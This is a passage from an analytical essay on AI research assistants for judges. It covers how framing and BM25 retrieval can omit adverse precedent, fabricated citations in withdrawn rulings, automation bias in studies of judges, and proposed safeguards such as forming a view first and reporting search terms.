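In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, proposes that the software prompt the judge to state the issue before it offers anything, then show that statement beside the parties' versions. If the judge's wording follows one brief almost exactly, the judge can ask whether that side is right or whether the judge just read its wording first. She acknowledges that a bad version of this check could reinforce a first instinct instead of testing it, and wants designers to validate it. The check would also create a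 record of the judge's private thinking, which she says needs the same protection as draft opinions.

### The parties' briefs

A fair objection is that judges have always worked with framed material. The company's lawyers write that the engineer "walked out", hers write that she "left", and the judge reads both knowing that lawyers choose their words to win. One more slightly slanted document seems unlikely to make much difference.

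But the other side can answer a brief. If the company's lawyer writes "walked out", the engineer's lawyer can quote the transcript in reply. Nobody is responsible for replying when the assistant's note uses the phrase. The judge also has less reason to be suspicious of the note, because the assistant has no client and, unlike the chambers that wrote a Supreme Court memo, no known politics.

This reply applies to law clerks too, since no opponent answers their memos either. But a clerk's habits of phrasing affect one judge for a year or two, while a popular AI product could bring one set of habits to hundreds of courts.

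Opposition also doesn't always work as well as the reply assumes. The research on counter-anchors suggests that a second figure doesn't cancel the effect of the first. A litigant without a lawyer may not notice the company's framing, let alone answer it. In that case, a plainly worded note from an assistant could give the judge a fairer picture than the briefs do.

That depends on how the assistant handles the framing in the briefs, and models are themselves susceptible to framing. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded news headlines and found that models from four developers changed their ratings of how misleading or severe the headlines were. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models read extra information before they chose between a safe option and a gamble, with both options described in terms of either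 gains or losses. The wording still swayed the choice in ten of the 18 combinations of model and amount of information tested, made little difference in two and had an unclear effect in six. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to this kind of framing, so newer assistants may do better.

An assistant that repeats the company's phrase "walked out" without attributing it does more harm than the company's brief, because the judge can't discount the phrase as advocacy. The assistant can avoid this by saying whose words they are: "The company says she 'walked out' (brief, page 6). She testified that she 'left' (transcript, page 112)."

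## Finding precedent, including the cases that point the other way

The wording of a judge's question also affects which precedents an assistant finds. Most legal research assistants rely on retrieval, so a decision that ranks too low in the search never reaches the language model. The risk is greatest when the search misses adverse authority, a precedent or statute that points against the conclusion the judge is considering, because the answer then makes the law look more one-sided than it is.

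### How JudgeGPT chooses ten passages

JudgeGPT is an assistant for Pakistani trial judges and shares its name with the article by Ferrari and colleagues. Its developers, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested it in a randomized trial and describe how its search works:

1. The developers collected 128,292 court opinions, dating from 1900 to 2024, and 943 statutes.
2. They cut each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens. Neighboring passages share 128 tokens, so a sentence near a cut keeps some of its context.
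3. When a judge types a question, the software ranks the passages with BM25, a standard method that compares keywords.
4. The software adds the ten highest-ranked passages, about 10,000 tokens in all, to the judge's question.
5. The model writes an answer using those passages and what it learned in training. Footnotes let the judge open the passages.

The model has a hidden standing instruction to "make sure to only cite cases given to you". This helps prevent fabricated citations. But if the search misses the controlling case, a model that follows the instruction won't name it, even if it learned about the case in training. The instruction also doesn't require the model to include decisions that point the other way.

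The limit of ten passages was a design choice. The models behind JudgeGPT could take in 128,000 tokens, or roughly 250 pages, including the conversation. Extra passages would have cost more, and any irrelevant text in them might have made the answers worse, but a lower-ranked precedent would have been more likely to reach the model.

About 85% of the opinions come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges commonly use when drafting judgments. Only 2,670 come directly from the country's Supreme Court. BM25 scores depend only on words, so a Supreme Court ruling gets no priority over a lower court's, and an overruled decision can score as well as one that is still good law. Developers can add rules to correct both problems.

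### The BM25 formula

BM25 gives each passage a score for every word in the question and adds the scores up. In its usual form, the score for one word is:

*score = IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))*

*IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))*

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the passage, *L* is the passage's length and *A* is the average passage length. *N* is the number of passages in the collection, and *n* is the number that contain the word. The developers choose *k* and *b*, often setting them to 1.2 and 0.75.

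IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight than common ones. Repeating a word also raises the score, but by less each time. With *k* at 1.2, a word that appears ten times in an average-length passage scores almost twice as much as a word that appears once. The formula also lowers the scores of long passages, but this hardly matters in JudgeGPT because nearly all its passages are the same length.

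### One case, two searches

The case of the driver dismissed for leaving his van unlocked, when a colleague had only received a warning, shows how much depends on the judge's choice of words. Suppose a collection of 100,000 passages includes these two, both of average length:

- The driver passage comes from a decision that upheld the dismissal of someone who left a van unlocked.
- The warehouse passage comes from a decision that overturned a worker's dismissal because the employer had only warned a colleague for the same offense.

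The table gives each passage's score for five words a judge might type, with *k* at 1.2.

| Word | Passages containing it | IDF | Driver passage | Warehouse passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dismissal | 5,000 | 3.00 | 4.12 (appears twice) | 4.71 (three times) |
| misconduct | 2,000 | 3.91 | 6.15 (three times) | 0 |
| unlocked | 100 | 6.90 | 6.90 (once) | 0 |
| inconsistent | 400 | 5.52 | 0 | 7.59 (twice) |
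| warning | 1,000 | 4.60 | 0 | 6.33 (twice) |

If the judge searches for "dismissal misconduct unlocked", the driver passage scores 17.2 and the warehouse passage 4.7. With "dismissal inconsistent warning", the driver passage scores 4.1 and the warehouse passage 18.6. The judge has described the case fairly both times, without asking for one side's precedents, but the first search uses words the company's lawyers would choose and the second uses words the driver's lawyers would choose.

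The warehouse decision would rank well outside the top ten in the first search. Any average-length passage that contains "unlocked" just once scores at least 6.9, so all 100 passages with that word could rank above the decision, including one about a burglary.

Many newer tools also use semantic search, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. This can match "fired" with "dismissed", which BM25 cannot. It helps less here because the two decisions rest on different legal ideas, and a question about misconduct is closer in meaning to other decisions about misconduct than to decisions about equal treatment. An agent can run several searches with different words, but someone still has to choose to search for equal treatment. If the agent does, it has helped decide which legal issues the judge considers.

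### Ten passages from four decisions

Ten passages can come from far fewer than ten decisions. Suppose the judge's first search returns nine passages from three decisions that upheld a dismissal and one passage from a decision that overturned a dismissal. Nine of the ten footnotes in the answer would support the company, although only three of the four decisions do. A judge who glanced at the footnotes could easily overestimate how settled the law is.

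Long decisions have an advantage because they contain more passages that could match. JudgeGPT's method splits a 10,000-token opinion into 12 passages, so a single decision could fill all ten places. Neighboring passages also share some tokens, so one useful sentence can count twice.

A passage may also mislead when read alone. Judges often set out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, and a search can return the argument without the rejection. A judge who opened the footnote but read only that passage would miss the rejection.

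Developers can fix part of this with little work by limiting each decision to two passages, grouping the footnotes by decision, and showing which court decided each case and who won. The two-passage limit would have made the judge's search return passages from at least five decisions. The search might still have missed the warehouse decision, but one long opinion could not have crowded out the others.

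### Wikipedia and the Irish courts

*User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment in Ireland that tested whether an easily found summary changes which precedents judges cite. Law students and faculty wrote Wikipedia articles about 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, at a time when very few Irish cases had one. The researchers paired the decisions by area of law, age and earlier citations, then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and held back the other.

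The researchers counted citations until the end of 2020. Publishing an article added about 0.12 citations a month to a decision, a 23% increase over the average of 0.52 in the year before. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the articles had no effect.

The result was much clearer in the High Court, which holds trials as well as hearing some appeals. Its citations of the published cases rose by 66%, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court showed no detectable change. Thompson and colleagues suggest that workload explains the contrast, since the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the appeal courts.

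The articles also seem to have influenced the judges' wording. Because the researchers had written articles for both groups, they could compare the later judgments with published and unpublished text. The judgments resembled the published articles more closely, even after the researchers removed all quotations from the articles. So at least some people were using the summaries themselves, not only following the links to the decisions.

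Those people may have been judges, their staff or the lawyers who wrote the briefs, which the researchers could not see. They argue that some direct use occurred in judges' chambers, because citations that supported the judge's conclusion increased while citations of cases the judge distinguished did not. If lawyers on both sides had caused the effect, they reason, both kinds should have increased.

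This part of the argument is weak. The Supreme Court cases already had about seven supporting citations for every contrasting one, so even a proportional increase in contrasting citations would have been too small to detect. Most of the extra citations, like most of the earlier ones, were neutral and only described the legal background. The articles may have increased every kind of citation. Irish judges have also criticized the study, and the researchers published a reply, according to Maynooth University's *Colleagues reject judicial criticism* (2025).

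Still, the main finding is good evidence that ease of access affects which precedents appear in judgments. This clearly matters for an assistant that gives a busy trial judge a short summary of whichever cases rank highest. But the experiment measured only citations. A judge can cite a different case for the same rule and reach the same decision, so the study can't show that a Wikipedia article changed who won.

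### The same search in six databases

Lawyers and judges depended on search rankings long before language models. For *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, Mart (2017) ran the same 50 searches in six American legal databases and compared the top ten results. She limited each search to the published decisions of a particular federal court or group of courts, so that all six databases covered nearly the same cases.

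On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten, and about 7% appeared in all six. Research assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's results relevant, compared with 57% for Lexis Advance and about 40% for each of the others (Fastcase, Google Scholar, Casetext and Ravel). The assistants agreed only moderately about relevance, so the small differences mean little. Mart warns that a list with two relevant cases may be better than one with eight if those two are the most important.

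Rankings also change over time. Mart ran one search, "right to receive information", in 2013 and again in 2016. Seven of the ten results in Lexis Advance were different the second time, although all seven new results had already been in the database in 2013. A judge and a losing party's lawyer who run the same search a few years apart could therefore read mostly different cases, and neither would know why, because suppliers have treated their ranking methods as trade secrets.

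Mart's numbers are out of date because the products have changed, and LexisNexis bought Ravel in 2017. But Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023) still used her experiment to illustrate how results differ between databases.

### Newer error rates

Researchers now mostly test the answers that AI tools write, not the lists of cases behind them. The lower of the 2024 rates for commercial legal tools was bad answers to 17% of questions. If that rate still held and errors were independent, a judge who asked five questions would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Ho and Martin's August 2026 comparison is more recent, but it was small and covered statutes instead of precedent.

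Williams argues that courts need to know three things about a tool: how often it fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reader is to catch them. Existing studies of legal AI measure only the first, for particular products at one point in time, and their methods differ too much for a fair comparison. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. New York's courts approve AI tools for their staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for research.

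Measuring how often a tool misses adverse authority requires test questions for which experts have already found the important decisions on both sides. An overall error rate is not enough, because a tool could answer nine out of ten questions correctly just because most have a well-known answer, and still miss the exception in the tenth.

### Fabricated citations in judges' own rulings

Most known fabricated citations come from lawyers and litigants, and judges or opponents can catch those before the court rules. In 2025, two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors.

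Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on June 30, 2025, in a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix. About three weeks later, the defendants' lawyers wrote to the court about mistakes in it. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed the mistakes in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed to the defendants statements they denied making, quoted passages that the cited decisions did not contain, and misreported the outcomes of some of those cases.

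Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary order on July 20 pausing a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate said in a reply quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025) that a clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant". The other judge blamed a law school intern. Both judges had signed the rulings, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Yet both said staff had entered the AI-assisted drafts on the court's public record before anyone reviewed them, according to FedScoop.

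These two cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a careful judge would have noticed the errors, but they show that a rule requiring review offers no protection when busy staff can skip it. The consequences were more serious than those of a fake citation in a brief, because Wingate's order had already suspended a state law.

In the best-known Canadian example, the newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case appeared to cite decisions that did not exist. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment relies on fake Supreme Court of Canada rulings, according to *Where's the source for this?* in National, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. The report still gave Quebec's judiciary a sense of urgency about its AI guidelines, according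 to MTL Blog's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026).

In another Quebec case, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because the arbitrator's use of AI had undermined the process (Arbitration Matters, *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*). The court considered the risks of AI, including invented authorities, even greater when a decision-maker uses it.

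Nobody knows how many rulings contain fabricated citations. Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*, reports that 284 Canadian judgments have noted faulty uses of AI, 37 of them in Quebec. But as National points out, such counts include only what judges catch and write about, and judges have much less reason to publicize a fake case in their own rulings than one in a lawyer's brief. In the CorMedix case, the defendants' lawyers found the errors, which a litigant without a lawyer might have missed.

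Software can catch the crudest errors before a judge signs. It can look up every cited case and compare every quotation with the original, word for word. Looking up the cases would probably have missed the CorMedix errors, since the cited decisions were real, but comparing the quotations would have exposed the false ones. Misreported outcomes are harder to detect and can do more damage. A draft that says a court ruled for the investors when it ruled for the company presents an adverse authority as a supporting one.

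Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia asks for the full decisions, not just their names and citations, because anyone who has to produce a decision will find out whether it exists. In one of his cases, a party cited 20 decisions, and the opposing lawyer could find only one, which was the decision under review. An assistant could likewise attach each decision it cites and mark the relevant passage.

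### The lawyer's duty to disclose adverse authority

Checking a draft's citations does not reveal the cases it leaves out. Williams cites a New York judge who described "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, which may, for example, ignore controlling appellate decisions.

Lawyers have a duty that deals with part of this problem. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may not knowingly fail to tell the court about a legal authority that meets four conditions:

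- it comes from the controlling jurisdiction;
- the lawyer knows about it;
- it is directly adverse to the client's position; and
- the opposing lawyer has not disclosed it.

The lawyer can still argue that the authority is wrong or does not apply. English solicitors have a similar duty to point out cases and statutes they know of that are likely to affect the outcome.

This is an unusual demand on someone whose job is to win. Lawyers in ordinary civil cases generally don't have to volunteer harmful facts. The law is different because the court has to apply it correctly whatever the parties say, and a mistaken ruling can become precedent for people who had no part in the case.

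### Whether the assistant should have the same duty

The argument for giving the assistant a similar duty is simple:

1. A judge must follow controlling law even if neither party cites it.
2. A judge who relies on an assistant's research may not learn about a controlling decision that the assistant leaves out.
3. The parties usually don't see the research and can't correct it.
4. Therefore the assistant should look for controlling authority against the conclusion under consideration and report what it finds.

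The assistant also lacks the lawyer's excuse for one-sidedness, because it has no client.

For the same reason, "adverse to the client" in the lawyer's rule has to become "adverse to the conclusion under consideration". If the judge has not formed a view, the assistant should report the main authorities on both sides. It should include authorities a party has already cited, because the judge may be relying on the research note to organize the briefs.

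The condition that the lawyer must know about the authority is harder to apply. A language model may have learned about a decision in training and still not mention it, and it is unclear whether that counts as knowing. If the duty covered only the decisions a search returned, a supplier could satisfy it by building a poor search, so the assistant needs a duty to search as well as to disclose. In the driver's case, it would have to run a second search with words such as "inconsistent" and "warning", perhaps taken from the driver's brief, and save some of the ten places for the results.

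Requiring the assistant to produce something for each side could create false balance. If nine appellate decisions support the company and the only contrary ruling is an old one from a trial court, presenting them side by side would make a settled question look open. A duty limited to controlling authority would not require the assistant to present the trial ruling. If the assistant included it anyway, it could give the court, the date and the number of later decisions that went the other way.

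A model told to find contrary cases might also exaggerate the relevance of a weak case or invent a case. The assistant must therefore be allowed to report that it found nothing, and should cite only decisions whose text it has retrieved.

Another objection is that looking for missing precedents oversteps the judge's role. In common-law systems the parties mostly choose the issues, and the assistant could end up helping whichever side had the worse lawyer. But judges already have to apply controlling law that the lawyers missed, and they can invite both sides to comment on a newly found decision before relying on it. The objection is stronger for persuasive authority, such as rulings from other countries, which a judge is free to ignore. An assistant could reasonably wait until the judge asks for those.

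Quebec's courts might object that deciding whether a precedent is adverse is legal analysis. MTL Blog reports that their guidelines let judges use AI to locate information in specified sources but not as a source of legal authority. A judge could try to comply by choosing the search terms personally, but the results would again depend on the judge's vocabulary. It seems better to let the assistant suggest decisions that may conflict and leave the judge to read them. Reading an irrelevant decision takes the judge a few minutes, but a party can lose the case if a controlling decision is missed.

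The hardest problem is a search that finds nothing. "No adverse authority" sounds like a finding about the law, and a judge who reads it may stop looking. Saying nothing might be safer, because the judge would then have more reason to check. The assistant should therefore describe its search instead of stating a conclusion. It should say which collections it searched, up to what date, with which words, and how many results it examined. If JudgeGPT had found nothing against the company in the driver's case, it could usefully have written, "I searched decisions up to 2024 for 'dismissal misconduct unlocked' and examined ten passages from four decisions." A judge who knows employment law might then notice that the search terms left out unequal treatment.

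## How much judges rely on what they are given

A missing precedent or a slanted phrase affects a ruling only if the judge relies on the assistant. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it for errors or omissions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in aviation and similar work have acted on wrong advice from automated systems and overlooked problems that the systems didn't flag. The report also cites evidence of automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether users must answer for the result, so a figure from aviation is a poor guide to how much judges would rely on an assistant.

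### Automation bias, anchoring and reasonable trust

Suppose an assistant prepares a note on the driver who lost his job after a theft from his unlocked van. If the note wrongly states that he never reported the faulty lock, and the judge repeats this in the ruling, the judge has accepted a wrong output. The judge can also miss a fact because the note omits it, for example by never looking for a colleague who got only a warning.

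Anchoring can affect even a judge who checks everything. The judge might reject the assistant's figure for compensation and still award something closer to it than before. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured the two effects separately in an experiment on estimating the percentage of tumor cells in tissue. It counted automation bias only when a participant's own estimate had been on the correct side of a 25% threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the participant's final estimate was wrong too. It measured anchoring as a proportion:

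*anchoring = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)*

Here *first* is the person's own estimate, *AI* is the machine's estimate, and *final* is the person's estimate after seeing it. If a judge first thinks the driver should get £8,000, the assistant suggests £12,000 and the judge awards £9,000, the result is 1,000 / (3,000 + 1,000), or 0.25, meaning the judge moved a quarter of the way towards the assistant's figure. The change may be justified, for example if the assistant included a loss that the judge had forgotten.

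Trusting a reliable tool isn't a bias. If a court has checked hundreds of a program's interest calculations and found no errors, a judge can reasonably accept the next one, even if it turns out to be wrong. Williams describes appropriate reliance using two rates: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Some studies measure only agreement. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which reports an experiment on parole decisions, measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI.

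Agreement alone can be very misleading. Imagine three judges who each receive 100 notes, of which 90 are right and ten are wrong:

| Judge | Notes accepted | Correct notes accepted | Wrong notes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 |
| Checks carefully | 82 | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 |
| Rejects 18 at random | 82 | about 74 of 90 | about 2 of 10 |

The second and third judges have the same agreement rate, but only the second is any good at catching errors.

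Another judge might reject many notes because of selective adherence, which means following advice only when it fits one's own view. Counting rejections would make this judge look independent, but the assistant could never change the judge's mind.

### Risk scores in criminal courts

Much of the research on real judges and algorithms concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

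Their best evidence is the first randomized field trial of such a tool, with a sample of 1,891. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, an American score based on nine factors. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rates about who would reoffend did not differ significantly from the control group's. The 70% doesn't measure the tool's influence, because the judges might have made many of the same decisions without it.

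Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which gave an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration, where 1 would mean the tools made no difference. The review describes the reduction as small, although a ratio of 0.63 would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. A better reason to doubt the result is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

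Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the influence of an algorithm's advice on sentencing in Virginia declined over time. If judges had treated the scores as a shortcut, their reliance might have grown as they got used to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think such results should calm fears of automation bias, though they want longer studies.

Judges can depart from a tool's advice often and still use it badly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that American judges regularly deviate from algorithmic advice, but that doing so usually makes their decisions worse. In more recent work by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm. Those judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent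 charge. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

Officials outside the courtroom can be much more likely to follow an algorithm's assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, but only about 18% of the prisoners it rated high risk did reoffend. This doesn't prove that the officials deferred too much, because the 18% covers only prisoners rated high risk, while the 3.2% covers everyone, presumably including many prisoners whose low risk was obvious.

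### Advice that fits the reader's own view

*Just Like I Thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, points out that two well-established biases could affect how officials treat advice from AI. Automation bias would lead them to follow the advice, while confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports a preferred conclusion, would lead them to ignore it when it contradicts their professional knowledge. People who know a subject well are also prone to confirmation bias, so a judge's expertise could help in spotting a bad note but also make it easier to dismiss a good one.

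Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants relied more on an algorithm when it predicted a high risk for Black defendants or a low risk for white ones. Real judges may have a similar problem. Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race predicted when Virginia judges departed from an algorithm's advice. Departures linked to race meant longer sentences for Black defendants, while those linked to the other characteristics were more lenient. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias may explain the racial pattern, but other differences between the cases could also explain it.

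*How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that workers seldom changed their decisions to match a score. When their decisions differed from the score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to historical data and didn't know the context. The study found no principled opposition to algorithms. The workers' criticisms may well have been correct, but a person can also use the objection about context to dismiss any score they dislike, and forget it when they like the score.

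With a summary, selective adherence would probably lead a judge to check some sentences and not others. A judge who suspects that the driver was careless might check the source of a sentence that favors the driver but accept one that favors the company without checking. Each check would be sensible, but the errors left uncorrected would mostly favor the company.

### Why a summary is different from a score

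Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately excluded legal search and document generation from their review, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't cover research assistants. Their own framework helps to show why the difference matters. The tool predicts from recorded facts *X*, such as age and criminal history. The judge also uses *U*, the things that the tool can't observe, such as remorse, and is affected by *ε*, irrelevant influences such as fatigue:

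*tool's prediction = f(X)*

*judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)*

The judge can compare the two and reject the tool's. If the judge reads only an assistant's summary of the record, however, the second line changes:

*judge's prediction = g(summary of X, U, ε)*

The judge now has no separate recommendation to reject, because the assistant's work has become part of the judge's own reasoning. If the summary omits the driver's text messages about the lock, the judge will form an independent view of the case, but as if the driver had never sent them.

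A summary also gives the judge less reason to be suspicious. The child welfare workers distrusted a number because it lacked context, but a summary is full of names, dates and quotations that look like context. Summaries are harder to study, too. Researchers can count how often judges override a score, but not how often they override a summary. They can check later whether a defendant reoffended, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the correctness of a legal opinion is much harder to measure.

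But summaries may influence judges less than scores do. A summary doesn't include a recommendation to detain anyone, and its errors may not affect the result. The judge usually also has the briefs, and the driver's lawyer will probably mention the text messages. This protection is weakest when a litigant has no lawyer or the judge decides without a hearing. In the Harvard experiment, summaries had no detectable effect on law students' opinions, but those summaries were only one sentence long.

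Some older research suggests that judges might not notice how much they relied on a summary. In a 1975 study of bail cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges said they considered a wide range of factors, but their decisions appeared to depend almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment on bail decisions, a rule with only two factors best accounted for 75.5% of the participants' choices. A judge's sincere statement that an AI summary was one source among many is therefore weak evidence of how much the summary influenced the decision.

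An AI draft proposes a result, which the judge can reject, but it also selects the facts that make the result look right. The Pakistani trial by Mehmood and colleagues comes close to testing how such drafts affect working judges, but it randomly assigned access to an assistant, not sound and flawed drafts. To measure automation bias directly, researchers would have to give some judges a draft with a known error and count how many signed it.

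### Forming a view first

The most obvious remedy is for judges to make up their own minds before they consult the assistant. Step 7 of the optional worksheet from the Cour supérieure du Québec and the province's other courts asks whether the judge has:

- formed an analysis before consulting the tool;
- avoided using its text as a starting point for the analysis or reasons, apart from strictly descriptive material; and
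- kept a trace of this earlier thinking.

A judge who answers "no" or has doubts should not use the tool.

Agudo and colleagues tested the first of these safeguards on 150 lay people in Spain. Each participant read three short criminal cases in which all seven witness statements pointed the same way, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system gave a correct rating in the first two cases and the opposite of the correct rating in the third. About half the participants gave their own rating before seeing the AI's, and the others gave it afterwards.

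In the third case, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had. This shows that the wrong rating did harm. It doesn't show that judging first protects people from a wrong rating, because the more accurate group had not yet seen it. When that group saw the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it, accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 34.2% for the other group at the same stage. A gap that small could easily be due to chance.

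Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong answer. Another 67 answered "medium", so counting only the participants who agreed with the AI would have missed most of the wrong answers.

A second experiment, with 260 people and nine more clear-cut cases, gave no more support for judging first. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31.3% of the participants who had judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others.

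Agudo and colleagues also describe experiments with more favorable results. In one by Green and Chen, people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a dish. When the AI's advice was wrong, those who answered before seeing it did better and followed it less, but they still showed some automation bias.

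These tasks took far less thought than a ruling. A judge who has written two pages of provisional reasons may hold on to them more firmly than someone who has clicked "high". That could also be a disadvantage if the assistant is right, because the judge might ignore a genuine adverse authority. In the first Spanish experiment, 63.2% of the people who saw the AI's correct ratings first got both of those cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone, but this benefit disappeared in the second experiment.

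Step 7 is also hard to apply to summaries. Judges can't analyze a case before they know what is in it, so taken literally, the first safeguard requires them to read much of the file before asking for a summary. As a workable compromise, judges could read both sides' briefs and the most important documents, then write down a provisional view and the facts it depends on before opening the summary. They would at least start from material that the parties had a chance to contest.

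The written trace is useful even if judging first does little to prevent errors, because nobody can otherwise tell whether the assistant changed the judge's mind. The judge can use it to see exactly what changed and look for the page in the record that justifies the change. Agudo and colleagues go further. They suggest that people decide first, the AI then gives a second opinion to catch their errors, and another person or a committee examines any disagreement. An appeal is a similar review, but the appeal judges don't normally see what the assistant wrote.

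### Links, prompts and training

Links to the source make each check quicker, but there is little evidence about how much they reduce over-reliance. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a Stanford study, gave reviewers the AI's recommendations and citations together, so its results can't isolate the effect of the citations. JudgmentLens also linked to the source, and its readers' test scores did not reliably improve. Links also don't show a judge what the AI left out, and a page full of them might make a judge feel that someone has already done the checking.

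Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a prompt that makes the reader stop and think. One example is requiring people to answer before they see the AI's advice, and another is Dominguez Braswell's proposal that software ask judges to state the issue first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for automation bias. How well a prompt works probably depends largely on what it requires. A busy judge can click through "Have you checked the sources?" without checking anything. A request for the losing side's best fact and the page where it appears would be harder to click through. But if the judge could get that fact only from the summary, the prompt would test the judge's memory of the summary rather than check the summary itself.

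Training can have different results depending on what it teaches. Judges in the Pakistani trial who received training tailored to the assistant were more likely to use it, but that doesn't show that they used it well. Williams objects that courts often substitute training for evidence, even though no trainer can teach error rates that nobody has measured. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written rules required a separate check of anything AI produced. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI.

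It might help more to tell users how often a tool is wrong. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants were told that a computer program predicted reoffending correctly 68% of the time, and they changed their own predictions in only 7% of cases. Agudo and colleagues think disclosing the error rate helps explain this. But participants had also made their own predictions first, which may have had the same effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much the disclosure mattered. Users can also rely on a program too little, since one that is right 68% of the time may be right when they are wrong.

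People's first experiences with a system strongly affect how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A supplier's demonstration with an easy file is therefore a poor start. A court could instead give new users a closed case they know well, with an AI summary that omits something important, and let them find out what they miss.

### The time it takes to check

All these remedies take time, and courts buy the tools mainly to save time. Williams describes a "verification-value paradox" in which more efficient tools produce more output to verify by hand, and verifying it often leaves little net benefit. Quebec's courts gave a similar warning about descriptive summaries.

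Suppose a judge needs six hours to read a file and two more to write notes for the hearing, and an assistant can produce the notes in minutes. A judge who still reads the whole file saves at most two of the eight hours, and less after comparing the notes with the record. Checking only the cited pages might take one hour and save seven, but it would not reveal what the notes leave out. Reading a random tenth of the file wouldn't solve this, because the judge would have only a 10% chance of seeing any given page.

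The objection depends on the judge otherwise reading everything, and many judges don't have six hours for each file. Their realistic alternative may be to skim the briefs or read a memo by an equally rushed clerk, so a partly checked AI summary could be an improvement. But nobody should describe that process as full verification.

The objection is also much weaker for tasks where checking is quicker than doing the work. Finding the one page on which a manager mentions "fresh energy" could take days in a 3,000-page record, but confirming that the page contains the phrase takes seconds. By contrast, the only complete check on a summary of the entire record is to read the record. Williams suggests that lawyers can split up such a task and use AI only for the parts they can verify. Judges could, for example, write the account of the facts themselves and use the assistant to locate passages.

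Another option for lawyers is to verify what they can and accept the remaining risk. This is harder to justify for a judge, because a lawyer can at least discuss the risk with the client, while the risk a judge takes falls on parties who may not know that the judge used an assistant.

Research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that complex tasks and time pressure may increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. Judges answer publicly for their reasons, which should help, unless their superiors expect them to agree with the software, as with FaXin in China. Courts partly control the time pressure. If a court responds to faster summaries by giving each judge more cases, judges will have less time to check the summaries.

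## Trials of AI assistance with judges and court staff

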